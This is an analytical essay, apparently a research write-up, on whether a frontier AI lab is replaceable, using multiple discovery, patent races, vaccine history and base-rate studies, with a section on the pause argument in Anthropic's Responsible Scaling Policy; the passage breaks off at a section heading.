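# Would another lab have got there anyway? Multiple discovery and patent races as evidence on how replaceable a frontier AI lab is

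## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Replaceability is the degree to which others would have produced the same result at about the same time if one actor had been absent. Sociologists of science ask about it for discoveries, and economists for inventions. More recently, people have begun to ask about it for frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability then available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab that is thinking of stopping needs some estimate of it, because stopping would delay a capability by years if rivals needed that long to reach it, but would change little except who gets there if a rival were only a few weeks behind. Nobody can rerun history without one company, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from discoveries that several people made separately, economic models of innovation races, and studies of what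 happened to a field after it lost an inventor or a team.

### Two vaccines, a week apart

"Would it have happened anyway?" combines two questions, when it would have happened and who would have been first. The covid-19 vaccines show the difference. The US medicines regulator, the FDA (2020), authorised the country's first vaccine, from Pfizer-BioNTech, for emergency use on 11 December 2020. It authorised Moderna's on 18 December and Janssen's on 27 February 2021 (FDA, 2021). If the other companies had kept their actual dates, removing Pfizer-BioNTech would have delayed the first US authorisation by a week and made Moderna first. Removing Moderna as well would have delayed it to 27 February and made Janssen first.

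| Company absent | First US authorisation | Delay | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 December 2020 | none | Pfizer-BioNTech |
| Moderna | 11 December 2020 | none | Pfizer-BioNTech |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 18 December 2020 | 7 days | Moderna |
| Both | 27 February 2021 | 78 days | Janssen |

Without Pfizer-BioNTech, another company would have finished first at almost the same time. Each of the two leading companies looks almost perfectly replaceable if only that one is removed. But removing both adds eleven weeks, more than the two separate delays combined, because each was the other's replacement. So we can't estimate the effect of one lab withdrawing by dividing up a claim about several labs, such as the claim that three of them stopping would add 5 to 10 years.

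The table assumes that the remaining companies would have kept to their dates, which is a big assumption. Moderna might have moved faster because it could be first, or slower because no one was ahead of it. The date of the first vaccine is also a poor measure of what a company contributed. Two suppliers can make more doses than one, so losing one might delay a country's first dose by a week but its hundred-millionth by much longer.

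The picture changes again if what goes missing is the research that both companies built on. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein. The injected mRNA leads the body's own cells to make the "spike" protein of the virus, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, picked out four inventions that they call indispensable to this:

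- Pieter Cullis and colleagues at the University of British Columbia pioneered the fatty particles that protect the mRNA and carry it into cells.
- Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania found how to modify mRNA so that the body does not treat it as an intruder.
- Barney Graham, at Vanderbilt University and then the US National Institutes of Health, led the work on the shape that the spike protein has before it fuses with a cell, which makes the better target.
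- Several groups worked out how to use RNA vaccines in people, from a first test in mice in 1993 to a first human trial, by the German company CureVac, in 2013.

The US government alone put at least $337 million into this work before the pandemic. The two products encode spike proteins with identical amino acid sequences, according to *Effect of mRNA-LNP components of two globally-marketed COVID-19 vaccines*, though the companies chose different lipids for the particles. Morten (2023) argues in *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine* that Moderna was not the driving force behind the spike design, the modified mRNA or the particles. He is a critic of Moderna's pricing and is less sure about the particles, but his account of the modified mRNA agrees with that of Lalani and colleagues.

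A third mRNA vaccine gives a rough idea of what losing one of these inventions would have meant. CureVac left its mRNA unmodified. *The Critical Contribution of Pseudouridine to mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* recounts that its vaccine reached 48% efficacy against disease of any severity in a late-stage trial, while Pfizer-BioNTech's and Moderna's reached about 95%. Some researchers blame the dose, since CureVac used at most 12 micrograms per shot, against 30 for Pfizer-BioNTech and 100 for Moderna. But patients do not seem to tolerate higher doses of unmodified mRNA, so the low dose may itself be partly a result of leaving out the modification. One company's trial can't settle this. But if CureVac's result is a fair guide, neither Pfizer-BioNTech nor Moderna would have had its December 2020 vaccine without the modification, and the US might well have had to wait for Janssen's. That wait would have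 been 78 days instead of seven, and longer still if Janssen's scientists needed any of the missing research themselves. Most vaccinated Americans would also have received a different vaccine, since about 92% of those fully vaccinated received an mRNA one, according to Lalani and colleagues' figures.

### The terms

*Delay* is how much later a capability first arrives anywhere because one actor is absent. In the vaccine example, counting only arrival in the United States, the delay from losing Pfizer-BioNTech is seven days.

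A *change of winner* means that a different actor reaches the capability first, whether or not the date changes. If the FDA had authorised both vaccines on the same morning, removing Pfizer-BioNTech would have left Moderna as the sole winner with no delay. The date can also change while the winner stays the same, since a leader that has been learning from a rival's published work may still finish first without that rival, but later.

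A *multiple* is a discovery or invention that more than one person or team makes independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. A *singleton* is one that only one person or team makes. Karikó and Weissman's finding about modified mRNA looks like a singleton, since the Nobel committee credits nobody else with it. But some singletons might have become multiples if they had been published later, because researchers have little reason to rediscover a result that is already in print.

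A *base rate* is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. Suppose a historian examines 100 past inventions and finds that 40 of them were multiples (the numbers are made up). Someone asking about a new invention would start from the base rate of 40% and then adjust for whatever is special about that invention. The choice of reference class matters a lot, because a hundred drugs and a hundred theorems could easily give different rates, and it isn't obvious which of them a large AI model resembles more.

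A base rate of multiples doesn't measure the time between discoveries. Two teams that reach the same result count as one multiple whether they are a week or ten years apart. Estimating a delay from this frequency requires a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that something not yet achieved will be achieved. If a team has a 5% chance of solving a problem in any month that begins with the problem unsolved, its hazard rate is 5% a month, and it will need 20 months on average.

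### An idea, a team or a lab

People who argue about replaceability often have different removals in mind, and evidence about one of them can be poor evidence about another.

If an *idea* is removed, everyone who depends on it loses it at once, so no rival can make up for its absence. For example, if mRNA modification had stayed unknown, both vaccines would have suffered.

If a *person or team* is removed, someone else can still find the idea. Whether they would have found it in time depends on how many others were looking and how much time they had. The Nobel Assembly (2023), writing about Karikó and Weissman's prize, describes a field with few people looking. Laboratory-made mRNA was unstable and caused inflammation, enthusiasm for using it in medicine was limited, and Karikó had trouble persuading funders that her project mattered. She and Weissman noticed that the bases in mammalian RNA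 often carry chemical modifications that laboratory-made mRNA lacks. They made variants with modified bases, gave them to immune cells, and found that the inflammatory response almost vanished. Several companies were working on mRNA by 2010, but the result had already been published. This suggests a long wait for a substitute. But a long delay in an idea can delay the resulting product only a little, or not at all. The pair published in 2005, fifteen years before the pandemic, so another team could have been seven or eight years slower and still been in time for the vaccines of 2020.

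If a *whole lab* disappeared, its published ideas would remain, and competitors could already use them. Its people would remain too. Karikó left the University of Pennsylvania in 2013 and became a vice president at BioNTech, taking what she knew to a company that later shared in the first US authorisation. But a lab's unpublished know-how and capacity to build at scale would disappear with it. Even Morten credits Moderna's own staff with developing a commercial-scale manufacturing process and improving the modified mRNA.

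How an AI lab leaves the field also matters. If it closes, rivals can hire its researchers and buy its computing hardware, whereas a lab that pauses may keep both. A long pause could therefore slow the field more than a closure would.

Studies of multiple discovery are mainly about ideas, studies of scientists' deaths are about people and teams, and models of innovation races are about whole firms. Only the race models directly match the question about a frontier lab, but they are the least grounded in data. An estimate for a lab therefore has to draw on all three and correct for the differences between a lab and what each one covers.

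### Where the answer carries weight

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on a view about replaceability in its main safety document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's own models. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement, among them that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. The policy itself rests the change on an argument about lone pauses, which Anthropic has kept through four later revisions. Laid out in steps, with the unstated one filled in, it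 goes like this:

1. The level of catastrophic risk from AI depends on what many developers do, so what matters to society is the total risk and not any one company's share of it.
2. Suppose one developer pauses to put safety measures in place, while others go on training and deploying AI systems without strong protections.
3. The others reach the capabilities that the pausing developer would have reached, and reach them soon. **(This is the premise about replaceability.)**
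4. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace, and the responsible ones lose their ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit.
5. The result could be a less safe world than one in which nobody had paused.

Anthropic claims only that this "could" happen, and adds that the situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The conclusion still depends on step 3. The argument is that if one lab pauses alone, the delay is short and the winner is a less careful lab. If the delay were long, one would have to weigh the time gained against the harm of a less careful winner, and the argument includes no way to do that.

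The policy also covers the opposite case. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress), and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it commits to delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so how long it must wait depends on its own estimate of that lead. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy does not cover.

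The policy also uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that a company's systems add relatively little risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" repeats the replaceability premise, that those risks would exist whatever the company did. If Anthropic partly justifies going ahead with this argument while judging the industry's risk to be high, it must publish what it knows about how its models compare with competitors'. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

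The same reasoning is common outside Anthropic. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* covers a 2026 petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories accept that "intense competitive pressure" would put any lab that slowed down unilaterally at too great a disadvantage, even though OpenAI did pause training after a security breach that summer. This claim is about the disadvantage to the lab that slows down. It can be true whether the rest of the field is two weeks or two years behind, so it supports step 3 less than it may seem to.

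Critics of the premise hold that a handful of labs set much of the pace, so if one stopped, frontier progress would be delayed and not just led by another lab. Others doubt that rivals and governments would carry on as before. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have spurred collective action, though they accept that the collective action problem is real.

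To make the estimate, we first decide what counts as the same result, then find how often independent teams have reached the same result in comparable cases. We use hazard rates to convert that frequency into a delay, which we adjust for how rivals respond when a competitor drops out and for how much depends on particular people. We then check the adjusted delay against the record of frontier AI before giving a combined figure for one lab.

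## Deciding what counts as the same discovery

Whether two people made the same discovery depends on how specifically we describe their work. Several people made electric lamps in the nineteenth century, but only Thomas Edison's laboratory is famous for one with a bamboo filament. The looser the description, the more multiple discoveries we count and the more replaceable inventors look. Anyone estimating replaceability therefore has to choose a description before counting, and much of the old argument over whether inventions are inevitable comes from people choosing different ones.

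### The case for inevitability

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled the best-known list of multiples for their article *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). The list has 148 entries, which they took largely from histories of science. They credit four astronomers with discovering sunspots in 1611, Adams and Le Verrier with discovering Neptune in 1845, and Bell and Gray with the telephone in 1876.

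Ogburn and Thomas explained such coincidences by the state of existing knowledge. Most inventions combine things that people already have, so once engineers have boats and steam engines, somebody will probably build a steamboat. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes their railway example: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Need alone doesn't explain the timing, since people wanted faster transport and fewer infant deaths long before anyone could provide them. If the timing depends on which parts are available, it matters much less which inventor is around to assemble them.

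Some inventions fit this account badly. The wheel may have had only one origin, even though rolling logs and draught animals were common. Nobody can describe the conditions behind the aeroplane fully enough to explain why it didn't come ten years earlier. An invention can be inevitable in this sense and still arrive a decade late, which would be a very long delay for an AI capability.

Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, generalized the idea in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle" multiples, and that singletons are the exceptions that need explaining. He drew on a larger collection of cases, which later accounts usually put at 264 and sometimes at 261. The discrepancy doesn't affect his argument much, because a list of multiples leaves out the singletons and so can't show which of the two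 is rarer, however long it is.

Merton's answer to this problem was that many singletons are forestalled multiples, meaning that others would have made the same discovery if publication hadn't cut their work short. His best example is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist. The University of Turku blog *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death and that other people made them again. Unknown results can't forestall anyone, so his case comes close to testing what happens when a discoverer is absent.

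Scientists' behaviour also gives Merton some support. The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the *London Review of Books*, counts scientists' concern for priority among Merton's more plausible arguments, since there is little reason to worry about being first if nobody else is close. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, mentions an American service, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, that existed partly to spare researchers the distress of finishing a paper and then learning that someone else had already done the work. This is decent evidence that scientists expect rivals to beat them, but weaker evidence of how often a rival would have done so, or how soon.

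The claim may also be impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a discovery made only once would have been made again if the first hadn't forestalled the others. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". An estimate of how replaceable a lab is needs a claim that could turn out wrong, such as "another team would have done this within two years".

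By 1963 Merton was fairly cautious about that sort of claim. He wrote that discoveries become inevitable only under conditions that are "still poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. If funders cut the number of people working on a problem to one or two, he argued, its solution might be far from inevitable within a given period. So his theory doesn't imply that a discoverer would be quickly replaced in a field with very few competitors, such as frontier AI.

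He also thought that genius makes a difference. Other people would eventually have made each of a great scientist's discoveries, he argued, but it would have taken many people of varying talent to make them all. Similarly, others might between them be able to produce all of a strong lab's results, even if no single rival could.

### Several inventions under one name

The 1922 list has imprecise boundaries, according to its own notes. The compilers' most serious difficulty was that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's. They counted Kant (1755) and Laplace (1796) as co-discoverers of the nebular hypothesis, the idea that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace gave far more scientific detail. But they left out Cesalpino and Harvey on the circulation of the blood because their contributions seemed too different. Where historians disagreed, the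 compilers followed the general practice, so the list has no single standard for what counts as the same discovery.

Jacob Schmookler, an economist, objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that such lists often put different inventions under one general name. The historian of technology Edward Constant took up the question in a 1978 article on steam turbines and water wheels. Gustaf de Laval's early steam turbine drove a single wheel at very high speed with jets of steam, while Charles Parsons's let the steam expand gradually through many rows of blades. Both men invented "the steam turbine", but an engineer who needed one of these machines for a particular job might have had no use for the other.

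Scientific theories raise the same problem. Ogburn and Thomas name five discoverers of the conservation of energy, all between 1843 and 1847. The historian Thomas Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, saw a "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the experiments and concepts from which scientists soon put the theory together, rather than one simultaneous discovery. If he is right, the five men supplied different parts of the theory, and removing one might have left a gap that the other four couldn't fill, even though an entry with five names suggests that each was replaceable.

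The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test in *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983). A finding should count as someone's discovery only if it was the central message of their work. He applied the test to the claim that other economists, in Stockholm and in Poland, had independently discovered the theory in Keynes's *General Theory*. Patinkin thought they had not, because Keynes's main point, that changes in output bring saving and investment into balance, was not their main point. The test makes sense for replaceability because an author who mentions an idea in passing may not have seen its use and might never have developed it.

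Merton's side has two replies. One is that differences between versions of a discovery matter only if they change what it does. *Displacing Science* (2024) sets out this view as a "principle of functional equivalence", which holds that ideas or technologies with the same function can substitute for each other. Its examples include the Turing machine and the lambda calculus, two very different mathematical descriptions of computation, as well as candles and light bulbs. The second pair shows how loose the principle can get, because candles would be a poor substitute for electric light across a city.

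*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) turns the principle into a measurement by treating papers as multiples if they independently displace the same earlier paper. It measures displacement by comparing how many later papers cite only the new paper with how many cite it together with its predecessor. This method doesn't need a historian to judge every case, and it catches equivalent work that goes by different names. But two papers can displace the same older one for different reasons, so the method doesn't answer Schmookler's objection.

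The other reply is that multiples survive much stricter definitions. Whitty looks at individual theorems, where it is easier to say exactly what each person found. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found what are now called the Bernoulli numbers, in works published in 1712 and 1713. In 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto proved a founding theorem about which problems are hard for computers, and Leonid Levin in Moscow found a roughly equivalent result at about the same time. *Re-inventing Willis*, a review of repeatedly discovered mathematical models, is even stricter and counts a rediscovery only if the second person reached the same thing in the same way. Almost everything in the review was still discovered at least twice.

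This reply seems the better of the two, and it shows that loose labels can't account for every multiple. It doesn't show that most discoveries are multiples, since both authors went looking for repeated cases. Whitty also describes a likely singleton. In 1998 Tom Fowler, a doctoral student, used a long, computer-assisted argument to prove a conjecture about colouring graphs. The argument relied on specialised techniques that few people could use, and Whitty thinks it very unlikely that someone else would have produced a proof that year.

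Even strict multiples can be decades apart. The branching process is a model of how a family or a chain reaction grows or dies out. *Re-inventing Willis* dates its first discovery to 1845 and the next to 1873. Ogburn and Thomas date Gregor Mendel's results on heredity to 1865 and list three botanists who reached the same results in 1900. If we accept those dates, they are evidence that genetics would have come without Mendel, but also that nobody else was close to it in 1865.

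Mendel is also a problem for Patinkin's test, because heredity was the central message of his paper and it still made little impression for decades. Merton points out that a discovery has to be noticed before it can affect a science, and that a second discovery makes it more likely to be noticed. So in estimating replaceability, we should count a rival's version if other people would have noticed it and been able to use it for the same purpose. It wouldn't need to have the same design, but not every early hint of the idea would count.

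### Inventors who knew of each other

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011) applies the case for inevitability to patents. Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, disputes the theory that patents bring us inventions we would otherwise lack. He argues that nearly all important inventions come from two or more teams working independently at about the same time. He cites Ogburn and Thomas as having found that singletons are rare. Their list can't establish this because it includes only multiples, but Lemley also adds case histories of his own.

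The telephone is one example. Alexander Graham Bell filed for his patent on 14 February 1876, the same day as Elisha Gray. Brian Potter, in a passage on the blog (Roughly) Daily, puts the gap at a few hours. Judged by filing date, Bell looks almost perfectly replaceable. But Lemley notes that Bell had not yet got his invention to work when he filed. The gap might be different if we compared the dates of the first working telephones, or of the first telephone services.

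Lemley's other well-known case is the steam engine. He writes that James Watt did not originate the concept but contributed one particular implementation of it. A very similar patent suggests that someone else was working along the same lines. Other engineers then looked for designs that would avoid Watt's patent, and one of those designs made steam engines practical. Crediting many people with the general idea and Watt with one version of it is a reasonable way to describe the history, but it makes Watt's replaceability depend on whether his version mattered.

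Lemley also cites evidence that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. But a patent can cover far more than the device its owner built, so a quite different product may infringe it. The second inventor may also have come years after the first.

A more serious objection is that near-simultaneous inventors often knew of each other's work. Lemley's own material includes engineers who designed around Watt's patent, and who therefore knew about Watt. Lemley also suggests that patents may be useful because fear of losing a race makes inventors work faster, which can only happen if they know, or at least suspect, that they have rivals. In mathematics, Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson both proved what became Wedderburn's Little Theorem, and Whitty describes them as being in close contact at the same institution during the critical period. Seki and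 Bernoulli, who worked on opposite sides of the world, look much more independent.

Two teams can have had contact and still count as a multiple discovery. If they relied on the same earlier research, each could still have finished without the other. But if the second team borrowed a step from the first, or hurried because of it, the second would have taken longer without the first. Counting such a pair as fully independent makes the first team look more replaceable than it was.

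### One lamp, three descriptions

The same history of the light bulb can lead to very different judgments about who made the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas's entry for the incandescent electric light lists Jobard and a collaborator under 1838 and Starr under 1846, but omits Edison. Lemley begins much later, with the lamp of William Sawyer and Albon Man, and describes Edison's contribution as finding a bamboo fibre that worked better as its filament. Potter pairs Edison with Joseph Swan because both patented incandescent bulbs in 1880.

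| What counts as the same | Who made it | Verdict | Effect of removing Edison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light from an electrically heated conductor | Jobard, Starr and others, decades before Edison | Multiple | No delay |
| A bulb with a carbon filament | Sawyer and Man, Swan, Edison | Multiple | Probably little or no delay |
| Edison's bulb with a bamboo filament | Edison | Singleton | This bulb might never appear |

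The first description is too loose for most purposes, because people in 1846 could not buy a useful electric lamp. The last is too strict, because most buyers would not have cared which plant the filament came from. The middle one is better, but the answer still depends on which features it includes. Edison's filament had a high electrical resistance, which made it practical to supply many lamps from one power station. Someone asking when cities would have had electric light should probably include that feature, and would then find fewer people who could have replaced Edison.

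So a useful description includes only what made the invention matter for the question at hand. It is best to write the description before looking at candidate matches. Otherwise, people can adjust it to fit what they already believe about whether inventors are replaceable, either by loosening it until a second inventor turns up or by adding details until only one is left.

### The same choice for an AI lab

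An estimator can describe what a frontier lab produces in the same three ways.

- *A general capability* is something AI systems can do, such as completing a day's programming work from a written request. Any lab's system counts, however the lab built it.
- *A particular method* is a way of getting there, such as training a model by rewarding it for correct answers to hard problems. A rival counts only if it would have found the same technique.
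- *A particular product* is one company's model, with its own behaviour, price and safeguards. No rival would have made exactly the same one, so at this level every lab is irreplaceable and the answer is not very informative.

A lab deciding whether to stop because of catastrophic risk should usually ask whether another lab would reach the same capability, since most of the danger comes from what a system can do. Anthropic's argument about pausing unilaterally is also about capabilities.

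"Programming" and "scientific research", like "electric light", are too broad to identify a single discovery. The description also needs a level of performance, and probably a cost. A system that finishes a day's programming work one time in ten is not a replacement for one that finishes it nine times in ten, and a system that costs more than the programmer may change little. Two labs' models can also get similar scores on a test but differ a lot in ordinary use, so matching scores don't show that the models have the same capability.

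The method still matters in some cases. Suppose a lab has found a way to build a capable system whose reasoning people can easily check, and its rivals would reach the same capability with systems that are harder to check. The lab's withdrawal might barely delay the capability but greatly delay the safer method. An estimate based only on capability would leave out the second delay.

Independence is also harder to assume in AI than it was for Seki and Bernoulli. Labs read each other's papers, test each other's products and hire each other's staff. When two labs reach a capability a month apart, the second may have needed the first to show that the approach worked. In that case, the month is a fair measure of how far behind the second lab was, but the delay could have been much longer if the first lab had never existed.

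Finally, anyone estimating how replaceable a lab is has to choose which event counts as a model's arrival. A lab can finish training a model, use it internally for months and only then release it. Someone worried about public misuse needs the release date. If the worry is that a lab will use AI to speed up its own research, the relevant date is when its staff began using the model, which outsiders often can't see.

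## How often independent teams reach the same result

To estimate how often discoveries are multiples, meaning that more than one person or team made them independently, researchers have to collect discoveries without regard to whether anyone repeated them, then count the repeats. The lists compiled by Ogburn and Thomas and by Merton contain only multiples, so they can't supply a rate. Several later researchers started from a whole population of discoveries, or something close to one. Their rates run from 0.02% to 55%, so anyone who borrows a rate without checking what the researchers counted could be wrong by a factor of more than 2,000.

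The low rates come from ordinary papers and patents. Matt Clancy reviews most of these estimates in *How common is independent discovery?* and concludes that a rate of about 2 to 3% is plausible for academic papers, and a much lower rate for patents.

### Ordinary papers

In a spring 1966 survey, published in 1974, Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. This had happened to 63% of them at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects, which makes the risk about 2.5% for a complete one. That is consistent with the career figure, since a scientist who finished 39 projects at that risk would have a 63% chance of being beaten on at least one. The survey's main weakness is that the scientists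 judged for themselves whether a rival's result was the same as theirs.

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, keep much better records. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The structure stays secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. A second team that deposits a structure of the same protein during those months must have finished without seeing the first team's structure.

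Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, searched the archive for such cases between 1999 and 2017 and found 1,611 races. These involved 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in their sample, or 5%, including both winners and losers. Counting each race as one discovery gives a rate of about 2.5%, close to the 2.9% of proteins that Clancy takes from Hill and Stein's 2020 draft.

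In one of their typical races, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University both solved the structure of the same enzyme bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its data seven months earlier, but Irvine deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, and Leiden followed on 3 April. The archive released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August. Without Irvine, the structure would have become public about two months later.

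This is probably the best count of multiples anyone has made, but it includes only near-ties. A team that was still working when the winner published isn't in the 5%, even if it would have finished within a year. Hill and Stein know such teams exist because the archive also records when each team collected its data, and they analyse those teams separately. The share of proteins for which a replacement was on the way must therefore be higher than 2.5%, but we can't tell from their main count how much higher.

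Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely a scientist was to lose a race between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average guess was 27%, while the real figure, based on the archive, is about 3%. Merton treated scientists' worry about priority as a sign that multiples are common, but at least in this field, scientists worry far more than the frequency of multiples justifies.

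Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for new words instead of new results. They extracted technical keywords from 6,456 papers in the field, which applies evolutionary biology to disease and borrows many of its ideas from other fields. They then looked for words that first appeared between 2007 and 2011. By Clancy's account, 3,488 new keywords turned up again in at least one later year, and 197 of these (5.6%) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those pairs of papers share an author, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3% is closer to the truth.

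Painter and colleagues then focused on five words that appeared in every later year: metabolites, chromatin, triglyceride, epigenome and exome. Twenty-two papers had introduced them, and 19 of the introductions (86%) were independent, meaning that the papers shared no authors and did not cite each other. Because the researchers selected words that several papers had introduced together, this shows that most apparent multiples in the sample were independent, not how often multiples occur. Schmookler's complaint about different inventions under one general name also applies to some of these multiples. One of the papers that introduced "triglyceride" was about the development of rats' lungs, and another was about the diets of Samoan adults.

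Michaël Bikard's method, like that of Li and colleagues, relies on citations. He argues that if later authors keep citing two papers together inside the same brackets, they probably regard them as the same discovery. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. That gives a rate of about 0.04%, which is much too low because most papers could never have qualified. Each paper in a pair needs at least five citations, and at least three papers that cite both must have their full text available. Clancy doesn't know how many papers meet these conditions. If one in ten does, the rate rises to about 0.4%, and if one in a hundred does, it rises to nearly 4%.

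Hill and Stein also point out that the method can't find a pair if the loser gave up without publishing or the winner took nearly all the citations. Bikard himself warns in INSEAD Knowledge that the method depends on how scientists share credit, and that inventors work under different rules. His pairs are useful for studying what multiple discoveries are like, but we can't get a base rate from them.

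### Ordinary patents

Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy calculates that this equals about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years.

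He counts every decision as a true multiple, even the 3.5% in which the office found no interference. Even so, 0.02% is probably far below the real rate of parallel invention. A rival counts only if it applied for a patent, claimed nearly the same thing and stayed in the dispute until the office ruled. A company that was six months behind and dropped its project would not be counted.

A looser test gives a much higher figure. Cotropia and Schwartz examined 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners later cited slightly more than 200,000 of them, about 14%, when rejecting applications filed between 2008 and 2017 for lack of novelty. But many applicants claim too much at first and then narrow their claims, so a rejection may reflect only a small overlap. To adjust for this, Clancy uses a second set of applications, in which examiners rejected 56% for lack of novelty at some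 point and never granted 32%. If lack of novelty caused all of those final failures, as he assumes, then about 57% of the applications rejected for it would ultimately fail (32 divided by 56), which reduces the 14% to 8%.

Clancy calls this an upper bound of about 8% a decade, but he doesn't put much weight on it. It is an upper bound only on how many patents somebody tried and failed to patent again. Some of those applicants had surely read the first patent and were trying to get a variation past the examiner. But engineers who search the records and find their idea already taken usually don't apply, and the 8% leaves them out. There is some evidence that people reinvent things because they don't know about earlier work. The US patent office used to publish applications only when it granted the patent. When it began publishing them after 18 months, later applications that conflicted with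 pending ones fell by 5 to 15%.

### When news of a discovery doesn't travel

All of these rates leave out Merton's forestalled multiples, in which a team stopped work because another had already published the result. The best evidence on those comes from periods when politics kept scientists apart. If discoveries are inevitable, two communities that can't read each other's journals should keep making the same ones.

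The First World War split European and American science in this way. Clancy describes a study in which Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. They also compared paper titles and found that the two sides' topics drifted further apart with each year of the war. The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians apart for much longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. When he was able to ask a Soviet colleague, he learned that Soviet scientists had already done a great deal of work on such problems.

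A capable community can miss a discovery for decades. But Borjas and Doran found no great change in the number of American mathematics papers, or in how often people cited them, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have already spread between the two countries, or that mathematicians on both sides may have found them independently. The second explanation would mean that the rate of independent discovery for ordinary papers is a poor guide to the rate for important ones.

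### Famous inventions

Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, published on his site Construction Physics, tried to measure the rate for important inventions directly. He took Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is meant to include only those with a profound and lasting effect, and kept the entries from 1800 to 1970. For each of the roughly 190 that remained, he looked for other people who had worked on the same thing. He accepted three kinds of parallel effort:

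- *A description* of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed its own, though he probably never built one.
- *A serious attempt* along plausible lines. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded.
- *A success or near-success*, such as Swan's light bulb alongside Edison's.

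Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55%) had at least one parallel effort, and in 72 cases (38%) the parallel effort succeeded or nearly did. These rates varied little between chemical, mechanical, electrical and medical inventions, and showed no clear trend over the 170 years. Potter quotes a source saying that seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other.

The 38% is the more useful figure for replaceability, since a rival who only described a device might never have built it. It still needs some care because Potter set no limit on the time between the two efforts. He treats early telegraph designs from 1804 onwards as parallels to Samuel Morse's, begun in 1832. He also treats de Laval's and Parsons's steam turbines as a multiple, although one could not always have replaced the other. He tried to leave out copying, such as Thomas Hancock's rubber process,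 which Hancock apparently began after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. But when historians called two efforts independent, he generally accepted their judgment.

The same figures are also a reason to doubt that all great inventions are multiples, which Lemley comes close to claiming. Potter's definition is broad and the inventions he studied are famous, yet he found no parallel effort for about 85 of them.

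Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, looked for simultaneous discoveries in physics. They trained a model on the citations among 332,518 physics papers, giving each paper a position based on how later researchers used it, and picked out the pairs of papers from the same year that lay closest together. Among the papers in those pairs, 80 had more than 300 citations. The researchers checked these by hand and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. Because the papers had been selected for their closeness, this 80% share doesn't show that the overall rate is higher in physics.

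Only 34 of the 64 were independent, though. In the other 30, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, which doesn't count as a multiple here. Even 34 out of 80 measures how well the algorithm works rather than the base rate, because the algorithm had already selected papers that looked like twins. To get a base rate, the researchers would have had to check all the highly cited physics papers, including those with no near neighbour.

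### Why the rates are so far apart

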